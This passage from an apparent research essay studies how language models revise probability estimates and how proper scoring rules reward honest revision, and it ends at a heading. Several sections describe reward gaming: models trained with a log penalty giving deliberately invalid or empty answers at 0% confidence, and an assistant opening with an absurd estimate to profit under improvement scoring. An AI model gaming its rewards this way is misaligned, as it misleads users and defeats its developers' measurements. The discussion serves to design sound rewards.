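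Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' shifts were much too small, but some of that may come from the measurements. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't record a move from 60% to 65%, which is the paper's example of a sensible revision. The scale isn't the whole explanation, because probabilities taken from the models' internal outputs don't have this limit and matched the crowd about as rarely. The researchers also put the crowd's forecasts through a formula that turns 100% into 73%, which makes the size of the shifts hard to compare.

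The paper doesn't report the size of upward and downward revisions separately, though the models' mistakes lean upward. When asked for a direction, the smallest model often answered "up" when the crowd's estimate had fallen or stayed the same. The larger models favoured "no change", but after seeing a series of news items, they more often answered "up" when the crowd's estimate hadn't changed. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, these errors rose from 221 to 278. All the models are small by current standards.

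There is less evidence on whether models revise too late. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, had models forecast 1,367 events that people were also betting on. Although the models had access to recent news and market prices, they took in information more slowly than the betting markets as the events approached. A reluctance to revise could explain this lag, but so could misreading the sources.

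### Over-reaction to weak evidence

Akke and colleagues found the opposite problem in stronger models. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, laboratory searches such as finding the best ingredients for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, the models chose a batch of experiments and saw results from existing data. A separate model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option, such as a particular solvent, was to be part of the best combination.

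All five models over-reacted on every dataset where the researchers could measure over-reaction. In each round, their probabilities moved more than their uncertainty fell, and the slope was negative, even after correction for measurement error. The first set of results moved the probabilities about three times as much as later ones. The same thing happened when the researchers disguised the chemistry as an abstract puzzle, so it didn't depend on what the models knew about the subject.

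He and colleagues' models received no new data, while these models kept receiving noisy results, which may explain the different findings. The strength of the evidence may matter too. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Akke and colleagues cite work in which language models also overreacted to weak evidence in a card-drawing task.

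A test for a revision penalty should therefore vary the strength of the news. Weak bad news about the bridge, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, should lower the estimate from 70% to 65%. Strong bad news, with a ratio of 0.05, should lower it to about 10%. An assistant that has learned to avoid revising should lower its estimate too little in both cases. One that drops to 55% on the weak news and only to 30% on the strong news has a different fault, which is trouble judging the strength of evidence.

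### Raising an estimate and lowering it

The most direct comparison of upward and downward revisions comes from medicine. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had models estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then kept the earlier estimate fixed and altered the patient's breathing measurements to look better or worse by matching amounts. These are the average changes across 4,545 cases, in percentage points:

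| Strength of the new evidence | Patient worse | Patient better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

The model raised its estimates much more readily than it lowered them. This is partly because an estimate of 20% has more room to rise than to fall, so Zeng and Zhang divided each revision by the furthest the estimate could have moved in that direction. After this adjustment, the gap reversed slightly for subtle evidence but remained for moderate and strong evidence.

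Their adjustment doesn't fully solve the problem, because even a rational forecaster would seem to favour downward revisions at low estimates and upward ones at high estimates. Suppose the estimate starts at 30% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 for or against. Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 60%, which is 43% of the distance to 100%, or lowers it to about 11%, which is 64% of the distance to 0%. Starting from 70%, the figures swap. Zeng and Zhang found the largest upward lean, 0.32, among the patients with the lowest starting estimates, where the adjustment should favour downward revisions. Among the other patients, the lean was between 0.04 and 0.07, which the adjustment alone may explain.

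The result may still reflect caution about calling a patient safe rather than a reluctance to lower estimates, because a higher number always meant a sicker patient in this task. Asking for the probability that the patient will *not* need a ventilator would separate the two explanations. Bad news would then lower the number, so caution would still produce larger revisions after bad news, while reluctance to lower estimates would produce larger revisions after good news. Changes of equal size in a breathing measurement also may not be equally informative. The main model, Qwen3-8B, was barely better than chance at ranking patients by risk, so its revisions may be a poor guide to those of more capable models.

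*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines how models revise a belief after its support is withdrawn, which suggests a better-matched test of upward and downward revisions. In the rater experiment, the estimate for the bridge started at 47% and rose to 70% after news of a state grant. If the user then says the grant story was false, the estimate should return to 47%. In a second conversation, the user reports a postponed hearing, which lowers the estimate to 20%, and then retracts the report, so the estimate should rise back to 47%. Each retraction cancels exactly the evidence that came before it, so the developer doesn't have to judge whether the good and bad news are equally strong. If the assistant returns to 47% from 20% but stays above 47% when coming down from 70%, it is biased against lowering its estimate.

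### Clinging to an answer and giving way

A revision penalty depends on the assistant's earlier answer, so it should matter most when that answer is visible in the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice from what it was told was another model with a stated accuracy, and then gave a final answer. The prompt showed the model's first answer half of the time and replaced it with "xx" the rest of the time.

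The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The 32.5% includes some random variation, since a model answering the same question again doesn't always choose the same option. But when the first answer was visible and there was no opposing advice, the model never changed it.

When the advice did disagree, the models over-reacted. Bayes' rule gives the right response here because the prompt states how accurate the adviser is. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, then

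$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 1.71$$

which is a confidence of about 63%. The model should become less sure but keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice, in a way that Bayes' rule can't justify. Confidence in their own answers fell too readily, whereas Zeng and Zhang's model was slow to lower the probability of an event.

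The two effects in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment can offset each other in the overall revision rate. A model that sticks too closely to its visible answer but over-reacts to criticism might revise about as often as it should, but in the wrong cases. The over-reaction also isn't necessarily sycophancy, since the advice was presented as coming from a model of known accuracy, not from a user. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) proposes varying the source by presenting the same information either as "something else you learned" or as something that "someone said". A smaller revision after hearsay can be reasonable, but a larger one would suggest that the model is responding to the speaker.

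Models that give way under pressure don't always become less confident, whether that confidence is stated or measured. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions and then tried to talk it out of its answers. It went from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy also grew by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions, mostly because it was too confident after the challenge. A user would see the model give a new answer as confidently as the old one, rather than honestly lower its confidence.

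Their remedy, MTCal, leaves the model unchanged and trains a small separate network to predict, from the model's internal activations, how often answers like the current one are right at that point in a conversation. On trivia questions, this cut the confidence gap after the challenge from 26 percentage points to 2. A companion method, ConfChat, uses the improved confidence scores to choose the model's words and keeps the first answer as a candidate alongside the new one. It kept accuracy fairly stable under persuasion. But the researchers tested it against misleading users, and a method that can bring back the first answer might also block a revision that good evidence supports. Ma and colleagues found that training models to resist pressure had this effect.

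### Confidence that grows with the conversation

Confidence can also rise just because a conversation gets longer. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open models play guessing games in which each turn added a clue. In some versions they replaced a clue with filler, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes." In a city-guessing game, the filler raised the probability Qwen2.5-72B gave to its guess being correct from 52% to 67%. Such a drift would offset part of any downward revision and could look like a reluctance to revise.

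The researchers got better results by asking whether the clues were sufficient to rule out every other answer, instead of asking whether the guess was correct. With Llama 3.1 70B, confidence on this measure fell from 14% to 3% after a filler clue. The measure was also much better calibrated in the city game, where confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 80 for the usual question. The method suits puzzles with one right answer, but it wouldn't suit the bridge because no evidence available in October could rule out either result.

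One of their two measures of quality is whether confidence rises from turn to turn. That is reasonable when every clue helps, but even in these games a clue can rule out the model's current guess, which should lower its confidence in that guess. A developer who applied the same measure to ordinary conversations would penalize models for lowering their confidence.

### Whether preference training is the cause

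Models could keep their first estimates for reasons unrelated to raters. They may learn to do so in pretraining, because people who state an opinion in writing usually stick to it for the rest of the text. They may also learn it from examples written by a developer's staff, which models commonly imitate before preference training begins, if the assistant in those examples never changes its mind.

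Prompts seem to matter less, at least in the published tests. In experiments by He and colleagues, the average slope was 0.072 when they told models to think critically and challenge their first view, 0.082 when they told models to defend it, and 0.075 when they gave neither instruction. These differences are within the margin of error. Zeng and Zhang likewise found that telling models to weigh the evidence first, or to avoid anchoring on the earlier estimate, didn't make revisions reliable.

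EvolveCast comes closest to a before-and-after comparison by pairing ordinary models with reasoning models. The reasoning models agreed better with the crowd, by 9 to 12 percentage points in the two larger pairs. But their extra training was in reasoning, and the ordinary models had already learned to follow instructions, so the comparison can't show what preference training did.

A proper test would compare one model at three stages: after pretraining, after training on written examples, and after preference training. Researchers would give each version the bridge conversations from the rater experiment, in which both facts are known by the end and the right estimate is 40% whatever the assistant said first. They would write the earlier turns themselves, so every version continues from the same text. They would read each estimate from the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of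 numbers, because a model that has only been pretrained may not answer questions reliably.

With invented results, the last two stages might look like this:

| Version of the model | Final estimate after an earlier 70% | Final estimate after an earlier 40% | Pull of the earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 45% | 41% | 4 points |
| After preference training | 52% | 41% | 11 points |

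Preference training would then account for 7 of the 11 points. The comparison uses the difference between the two conversations because preference training may also make a model more confident or optimistic in general, which would affect both columns. A third conversation that starts at 20% and rises to 40% would show whether the earlier estimate also makes the assistant revise upward too little.

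Even this result wouldn't prove that a dislike of revision caused the change, since preference training alters many behaviors at once. To test that, a developer could train two copies of the same model with reward models that differ only in whether they penalize revision. If the extra 7 points appear only in the copy trained with the penalty, the penalty is responsible, and the effect should grow as training moves the model further from its starting point. If both copies show the extra points equally, the developer should look for the cause elsewhere in the training.

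## Scoring revisions with proper scoring rules

A developer can check raters' verdicts against later events, whether or not raters cause an assistant's reluctance to revise. For each revision, the developer keeps the old and new estimates, waits for the result, and computes the Brier score of both. Lower scores are better, so the gain from revising is the old score minus the new one. For the bridge, the gain is −0.27 if the council approves and +0.33 if it doesn't. If the average gain across a large batch of conversations was positive but raters mostly preferred the old estimates, they preferred the less accurate numbers. The developer can then grade the estimates by Brier score and have raters grade only the explanations.

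### Why honest estimates score best

Suppose the assistant believes that an event has probability *p* and states *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so the assistant should expect a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The stated number affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is proper. A misstatement raises the expected score by the square of its size. An assistant that believes 40% and says 70% has an expected score of 0.24 + 0.09, or 0.33. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call the increase, here 0.09, the score's divergence in their review, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. In practice, as Brier wrote in 1950, forecasters who think they can beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones are fooling themselves unless they have the skill to justify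 those forecasts.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the other common choice. Its penalty is −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. The expected penalty and its slope are

$$L(q)=-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q),\qquad L'(q)=\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the expected log penalty is lowest at *q* = *p*. Misstating the probability raises this penalty by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and stated probabilities. In the bridge example, the expected log penalty is 0.87 for holding at 70% and 0.67 for revising to 40%.

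Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the estimate and the outcome, an assistant that believed a claim was 40% likely and reported *q* would have an expected penalty of 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is lowest when *q* is zero. Training on that score would teach the assistant to round 40% down to 0% and 60% up to 100%.

### Estimates near 0 and 1

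The Brier and log scores differ most when an event happens after the assistant has called it very unlikely.

| Stated probability of an event that happens | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The log score gives more credit than the Brier score for correct revisions near 0% or 100%. Correct revisions from 50% to 41% and from 10% to 1% both improve the expected Brier score by 0.0081. The expected log score improves by 0.016 for the first revision and by 0.071 for the second, more than four times as much.

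To understand the difference, we can imagine many users who each act if the probability is above their own threshold. One would buy land near the bridge at a 20% chance of approval, another only at 80%. The revision from 70% to 40% changes the decisions of users whose thresholds lie between those numbers. Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's result that a proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of such users' losses, with the weights depending on the threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives threshold *c* a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

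Other weights are possible. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scores as training rewards, including one that concentrates on thresholds near 50% and one that emphasizes low probabilities. All five reward honest forecasts, but the trained models differed.

The log score distinguishes sharply between 1% and 0.1%, which is useful for an assistant that often discusses rare but serious dangers. But a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes the average penalty infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by treating forecasts below 0.1% as 0.1% and those above 99.9% as 99.9%. This caps the penalty at about 6.9, but it also leaves the assistant no reason to distinguish between 0.1% and one in a million.

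The log score can also fail when the assistant chooses the answer as well as its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give one point for a right answer and subtract a penalty for misjudged confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the assistant states *p* as its confidence, the Brier version gives an average score of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², so answers more likely to be right always score higher on average. But with the log penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores zero. The assistant would score higher by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Forecasts like the one about the bridge don't have this problem, because the assistant can't choose what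 the council does.

### A contradicted revision still loses points

One could object that a proper score has the same fault as a biased rater, since it also penalizes the assistant for a correct revision if the council then approves the bridge.

No method that compares estimates with outcomes can avoid this in single cases. The difference is in the sizes of the gains and losses. When an assistant lowers an estimate from *a* to *b* and the true probability is *p*, the expected gain in Brier score is

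$$(a-b)(a+b-2p)$$

The expected gain from lowering the estimate from *a* to *b* is positive whenever *p* is below the midpoint between the two estimates, which is 55% for the bridge. For a correct revision, where *b* equals *p*, the gain is (*a* − *b*)², or 0.09 for the bridge. Honesty therefore improves the score on average, but it may not do so with a rater who exaggerates the losses or plays down the gains.

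The developer therefore shouldn't use the score to overrule a rater on a single conversation, because the rater may have judged the evidence well and the score may be mostly luck. In conversations written for an experiment, the developer can remove the luck by scoring each estimate against the right probability instead of the outcome. Holding at 70% then gets a penalty of 0.09 and revising to 40% gets no penalty, whatever the fictional council decides.

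### Three ways to score a conversation

A conversation with several estimates needs a rule for combining their scores. The developer can score only the last estimate, average the scores of all the estimates, or reward the improvement from each turn to the next. If *B*<sub>t</sub> is the Brier penalty at turn *t*, the improvements over *T* turns add up to

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}(B_{t-1}-B_t)=B_1-B_T$$

If each revision earns a reward equal to the reduction in the scoring rule's penalty, the middle terms cancel and the total reward is the first penalty minus the last. The assistant can therefore raise its total reward by making its first estimate as bad as possible.

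In the bridge example, the honest estimate is 70% before the finance committee meets. After the committee's decision, the assistant will revise its estimate to 40% or about 86%. The table compares an honest first estimate with a deliberate 0%, assuming the second estimate is honest in both cases.

| Opening estimate | Last estimate only (penalty) | Average of both turns (penalty) | Improvement (reward) |
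|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Improvement scoring gives the dishonest assistant about eleven times as much reward as the honest one. Scoring only the last estimate neither rewards nor discourages the bad first estimate, which a user may act on. Averaging the penalties across turns discourages it, and gives the assistant no reason to stick to its first estimate, because nothing it says later can change the first penalty.

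Improvement payments come from prediction markets, where they work better. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) introduced a market scoring rule in which anyone can change the current estimate. They receive the score of their new estimate and pay the score of the one they replaced. The total cost again depends only on the first and last estimates, but the organizer sets the first one, so no trader can profit by making it bad. A developer could copy this by measuring the assistant's opening estimate against a fixed reference, such as the share of past bridge projects that won approval. The opening estimate would then cancel out of the total, which would make this the same as scoring only the last estimate.

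Even with a fixed reference, rewards for improvement guarantee honesty only under limited conditions. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, point out that someone who trades more than once may first mislead other traders and later profit by correcting them. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment with AI traders, similarly states that traders in its market move the price to their true belief if they are risk-neutral and care only about the current round. An assistant that writes all of its replies in a conversation can plan ahead. It might learn to open with an absurd estimate because this provokes users into supplying evidence that improves its last estimate.

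Improvement scoring also gives no reward to an assistant that starts with the right answer and keeps it. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) notes this problem and addresses it by rewarding half the improvement plus half the new score. This suits the paper's purpose of rewarding useful exchanges between agents, but for probability estimates it would weaken the incentive to start badly without removing it. In a conversation with one revision, the blended reward equals the second score minus half the first, so lowering the first score still raises the reward, by half as much as under pure improvement scoring.

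Some methods for training search agents reward improvement without relying on the agent's stated confidence. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a separate, frozen copy of the model to calculate how much each piece of evidence the agent reads raises the log probability of the right answer, and that increase is the reward. The agent can't raise this reward by reporting a bad first estimate. *A²TGPO* (2026) instead uses the probabilities of the model being trained, and compares the first search with a baseline in which the model has seen only the question.

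In the bridge example, this kind of reward would still be negative when good evidence pointed to the wrong outcome. Reading about the postponed hearing would earn ln(0.4/0.7), or −0.56, if the council approved the bridge and ln(0.6/0.3), or +0.69, if it didn't. With a 40% chance of approval, the average is +0.19, so looking for evidence increases the reward on average.

Measures of calibration or rising confidence can't replace a proper score at each turn. For MTCal, Zhang and colleagues used ECE@T, which measures calibration separately at each turn. Like any calibration measure, it can't detect when an assistant ignores new evidence. For the guessing games with added clues, they also measured whether confidence in the true answer rose over the turns. This measure uses only the order of the confidence values, so a rise from 1% to 5% counts as much as one from 10% to 90%.

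### When scoring every turn stays proper

Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores is itself proper. A developer can therefore score every turn and keep the incentive for honesty, but only if the weight on each estimate doesn't depend on the outcome or the assistant's choices.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain what goes wrong if the weight depends on the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, let *w*<sub>1</sub> be the weight when the event happens and *w*<sub>0</sub> the weight when it doesn't. The best number to state is then

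$$q^*=\frac{w_1p}{w_1p+w_0(1-p)}$$

which equals *p* only if the two weights are equal.

Averaging penalties over turns can break this rule. Suppose a user asks about the bridge every month until the council decides, and the council either approves it after the first estimate or rejects it after the third. The first estimate then makes up the whole average after an approval but only a third of it after a rejection. An assistant that believes approval is 40% likely would therefore minimize its expected average penalty by saying 67%. Adding the penalties instead fixes this, because the first estimate counts the same in either case. But a sum also rewards an assistant for giving fewer estimates, so the developer should decide in advance when to ask for one.

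Discounting later results has a similar effect. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that forecasters should overstate the chance of an event that can happen early but can't be ruled out early. A small discount causes only a small distortion. If a rejection next year counts 90% as much as an approval now, a forecaster who believes the chance of approval is 40% should state 43%. When the event can also be ruled out early, forecasters still have a reason to misreport, but the direction isn't obvious.

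It can be much larger on forecasting websites that multiply a forecaster's Brier score by the fraction of the question's duration in which they took part. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) considers a question with a 10% chance of resolving "yes" in two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving "no" after a year. If someone takes part for only the first two weeks, their score gets full weight if the question resolves "yes" and about 4% weight if it resolves "no". By the formula above, they should state 74%.

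Scoring a revision by its percentage improvement over the first estimate can discourage correct revisions. After a first estimate of 70%, this measure divides the new penalty by 0.09 if the council approves and by 0.49 if it doesn't, so errors count more than five times as heavily after an approval. An assistant that now believes approval is 40% likely does best by saying 78%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios, which meteorologists call skill scores, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The distortion fades if the developer adds up the penalties over many questions before dividing.

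### How many resolved questions it takes

A proper score can take a long time to show that revising was right. In the bridge example, the two possible gains are 0.60 points apart, so their standard deviation is 0.60 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.29, which is three times the average gain of 0.09. To detect that gain with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 0.294}{0.09}\right)^2\approx 84$$

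independent questions with known outcomes. After ten questions, an assistant that always held its old estimate would still have the better total about 17% of the time.

For a correct revision from *a* to *p*, the number needed is roughly 31*p*(1 − *p*)/(*a* − *p*)². Small revisions are therefore very hard to verify:

| Correct revision | Average gain | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
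| 70% to 40% | 0.09 | 0.29 | 84 |
| 95% to 80% | 0.0225 | 0.12 | 223 |
| 70% to 60% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 753 |
| 70% to 65% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | About 2,850 |

Switching to the log score hardly helps with the bridge, which still needs about 80 questions. Testing a weaker claim helps more. To show that revising the estimate scored better than keeping it, the developer has to show that these events happen less than 55% of the time. Showing only that the old estimate was no longer right takes about 20 questions, because the developer just has to show that the events happen less than 70% of the time.

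The questions also have to be independent. Several revisions in one conversation share a single outcome, and a council short of money may reject every bridge in a year. If questions come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between score gains within each group, the developer needs about 150 questions instead of 84. Lerch and colleagues describe the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score difference between two forecasters by its standard error and can account for correlation between forecasts made close together in time.

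Scores can also mislead because some questions are easier than others. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) tracked the accuracy of betting prices on temperatures over the 48 hours before the result. Scores improved slowly at first and much faster in the last 12 hours. An assistant whose users ask shortly before the result will therefore look better than one whose users ask earlier. Comparing each new estimate with the old estimate for the same event avoids this problem.

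### Scoring only the cases that attract attention

Developers are more likely to investigate a conversation after something has gone wrong, which can make good revisions look bad. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after an extreme event, a forecaster does best by always predicting one. One of their examples is the trial of Italian earthquake scientists, who probably would not have been tried over a false alarm.

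The simulation compares a forecaster who uses the available information as well as possible with an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. This is a very large error, because the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better.

| | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecaster | 0.67 | 2.12 |
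| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

A forecaster who makes extreme predictions scores best when only the highest outcomes count. The same thing happens if a developer scores only the projects that the council approved. Rejections then have zero weight, so the best estimate is always 100% and every downward revision looks like a mistake.

Reviewing only conversations that drew complaints is a milder version of the same problem. Suppose users complain about one conversation in five when the council approves the bridge, and one in twenty when it doesn't. If the true chance of approval is 40%, approvals will make up 73% of the conversations under review. In this sample, holding at 70% will average a Brier score of 0.20 and revising to 40% will average 0.31, although revising is better over all conversations (0.24 against 0.33). The developer would wrongly conclude that the assistant gives up on its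 estimates too easily.

Using ratings to choose which revisions to score can bias the result. If raters knew the outcomes, the revisions they marked down will mostly be ones that turned out wrong, so scoring only those will make the raters look right. The developer should score every revision in the batch, or a random sample.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to show that grouping products by how many they sold makes even perfect forecasts look biased. The forecast for a product that sold nothing on a given day can only be wrong by being too high, because a forecast can't be below zero. Tichy recommends grouping products by forecast instead and checking whether average sales match it. In 1950, Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts this way and found that it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had given a chance of 80% or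 more.

To check revisions, the developer can collect all the conversations in which the assistant lowered its estimate to about 40% and count how often the predicted event happened. A rate of 55% would mean the assistant lowers its estimates too far, and 25% would mean it doesn't lower them far enough. Comparing these conversations with ones in which the assistant said 40% from the start would show whether the error is specific to revisions. The developer can also group conversations by the size of the revision or the reason for it without biasing the result, because the developer knows both before the outcome.

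The developer can also give more weight to important questions, such as medical ones, as long as the weights don't depend on the results. Lerch and colleagues examine proper scores that emphasize extreme outcomes while keeping forecasters honest. In their first simulations, these scores generally identified the better forecaster no more reliably than ordinary scores did. They also found that the dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When the forecaster had very good information, the ranking stayed correct even among extreme cases. Complaints are therefore a better guide to errors on settled factual questions than to errors in forecasts.

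### When the outcome is distant or never comes

Some users ask about events that are years away, such as whether a bridge will open by 2035. A developer who checks in 2030 will find that the only resolved cases are bridges that opened, and scoring only those cases recreates the forecaster's dilemma. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) studies how to score forecasts of when an event will happen if observation stops before some of the events have occurred. A simpler option for conversations is to also ask for probabilities with nearer deadlines, such as whether construction will start by the end of next year, because those forecasts can be scored at the deadline even if construction hasn't started.

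Another option is to use a later forecast from a crowd or a betting market in place of the outcome. Let *M* be the market's probability a month after the assistant's revision. If *M* is right on average, so that its mean is the true probability *p*, the expected squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-M)^2\big]=(q-p)^2+\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

The assistant can't affect the last term, so it still does best by stating *p*. The later price is also less noisy than a yes-or-no outcome. If it has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the developer needs about 14 questions instead of 84 to detect the gain from revising to 40%.

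This depends on the market or crowd being right on average. If the crowd has moved only to 60% when the right answer is 40%, holding at 70% gets a penalty of 0.01 and revising to 40% gets one of 0.04. The correct revision scores worse than holding whenever the crowd's forecast is above 55%. EvolveCast's comparison with the Metaculus crowd carries the same risk, which is probably greater for questions that few people follow.

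Betting markets often have a favorite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes are priced above their true chance and likely ones below it. The study of Polymarket's weather markets found that this bias changed over time, so a single correction may not remove it. If a market prices an event at 8% when its true chance is 3%, an assistant scored against the market price does worse by correctly moving from 10% to 3% than by staying at 10%. Prices for competing outcomes may also not add up to 100%, so the researchers divided each price by the total before computing event scores.

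Crowd forecasts can also be distorted by the rules used to score them. If a website's scoring encourages people to overstate the chance of events that may happen early, an assistant graded against their forecasts will learn to overstate it too. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* also shows that a crowd forecast of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 followed a very different path from estimates that adjusted for the passage of time. Many downward revisions should happen without any news, because less time remains for the event to occur. If an event has a 66% chance of happening within a year and the risk is the same every day, its chance should fall to about 42% if it hasn't happened after six months. An assistant that made this adjustment would seem to underestimate the chance when compared with a crowd that didn't.

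An assistant that can search the web could also copy the market price. Its estimates might then be accurate, but the score wouldn't measure whether it can revise them from evidence on its own. Questions without a public market would test this, but the developer would need a stand-in other than the market price.

Chen and Pennock describe peer prediction, a method for questions that nobody can ever resolve, such as whether the council would have approved the bridge if the committee had met on time. It scores each forecaster against the others' forecasts and, under certain conditions, makes honesty the best response as long as the others are honest too. Copies of one assistant would make poor peers because they share habits. If all but one stayed at 70% after the postponed hearing, the copy that revised to 40% would get the worst score. For these unresolvable questions, the developer can still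 use the BASIL check, which tests whether the revision follows from the assistant's own stated likelihoods, but an assistant can pass it with likelihoods that are wrong.

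## Training models on scored forecasts

A developer can also use a proper score as the reward in training. The model states a probability, the developer scores it against the outcome, and training makes better-scoring replies more likely. Researchers have done this with factual questions and real events, and the trained models generally became better calibrated. But most of this training used one estimate per question, so it is unclear how much it would help an assistant that has to lower its estimate from 70% to 40% during a conversation.

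### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. In RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the method of Damani and colleagues, the model also states its confidence *q* that the answer is right. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

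$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

With a log penalty in place of the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. To rule that out, a likelier answer must always have a higher expected reward. Let λ be the points for a right answer, and let *S*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) and *S*<sub>0</sub>(*p*) be the penalties for stating an honest confidence *p* when the answer turns out right or wrong. The expected reward and its slope are

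$$W(p)=\lambda p-pS_1(p)-(1-p)S_0(p),\qquad W'(p)=\lambda-\big[S_1(p)-S_0(p)\big]$$

The slope never becomes negative if the gap between the two penalties never exceeds λ. For the Brier score, the gap is (1 − *p*)² − *p*², or 1 − 2*p*, which is at most 1, so one point for a right answer is just enough. For the log score, the gap is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no fixed number of points is enough.

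Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next one. Under the log score, the model soon gave a deliberately invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. It kept guessing under the Brier score and was right 34% of the time. The log version didn't resort to invalid answers on ordinary factual questions, though it was slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%).

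In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
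| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness stated a confidence of 90% or more on almost every question. RLCR kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy and removed most of the calibration error on the training task. The RLCR model's confidence also became a better guide to which answers were right, which Leng and colleagues' fixes hadn't achieved. Asking the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced calibration error by less, from 0.36 to 0.23.

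Both parts of the reward are necessary. When the researchers kept the Brier penalty but dropped the point for a right answer, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. They prevented this by applying the penalty only to the part of the reply that discusses and states confidence. Forecasts carry a similar risk. An assistant can often choose which events to forecast, so if a developer rewarded it only for well-scored probabilities, it might learn to volunteer forecasts of nearly certain events.

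### Training on real events

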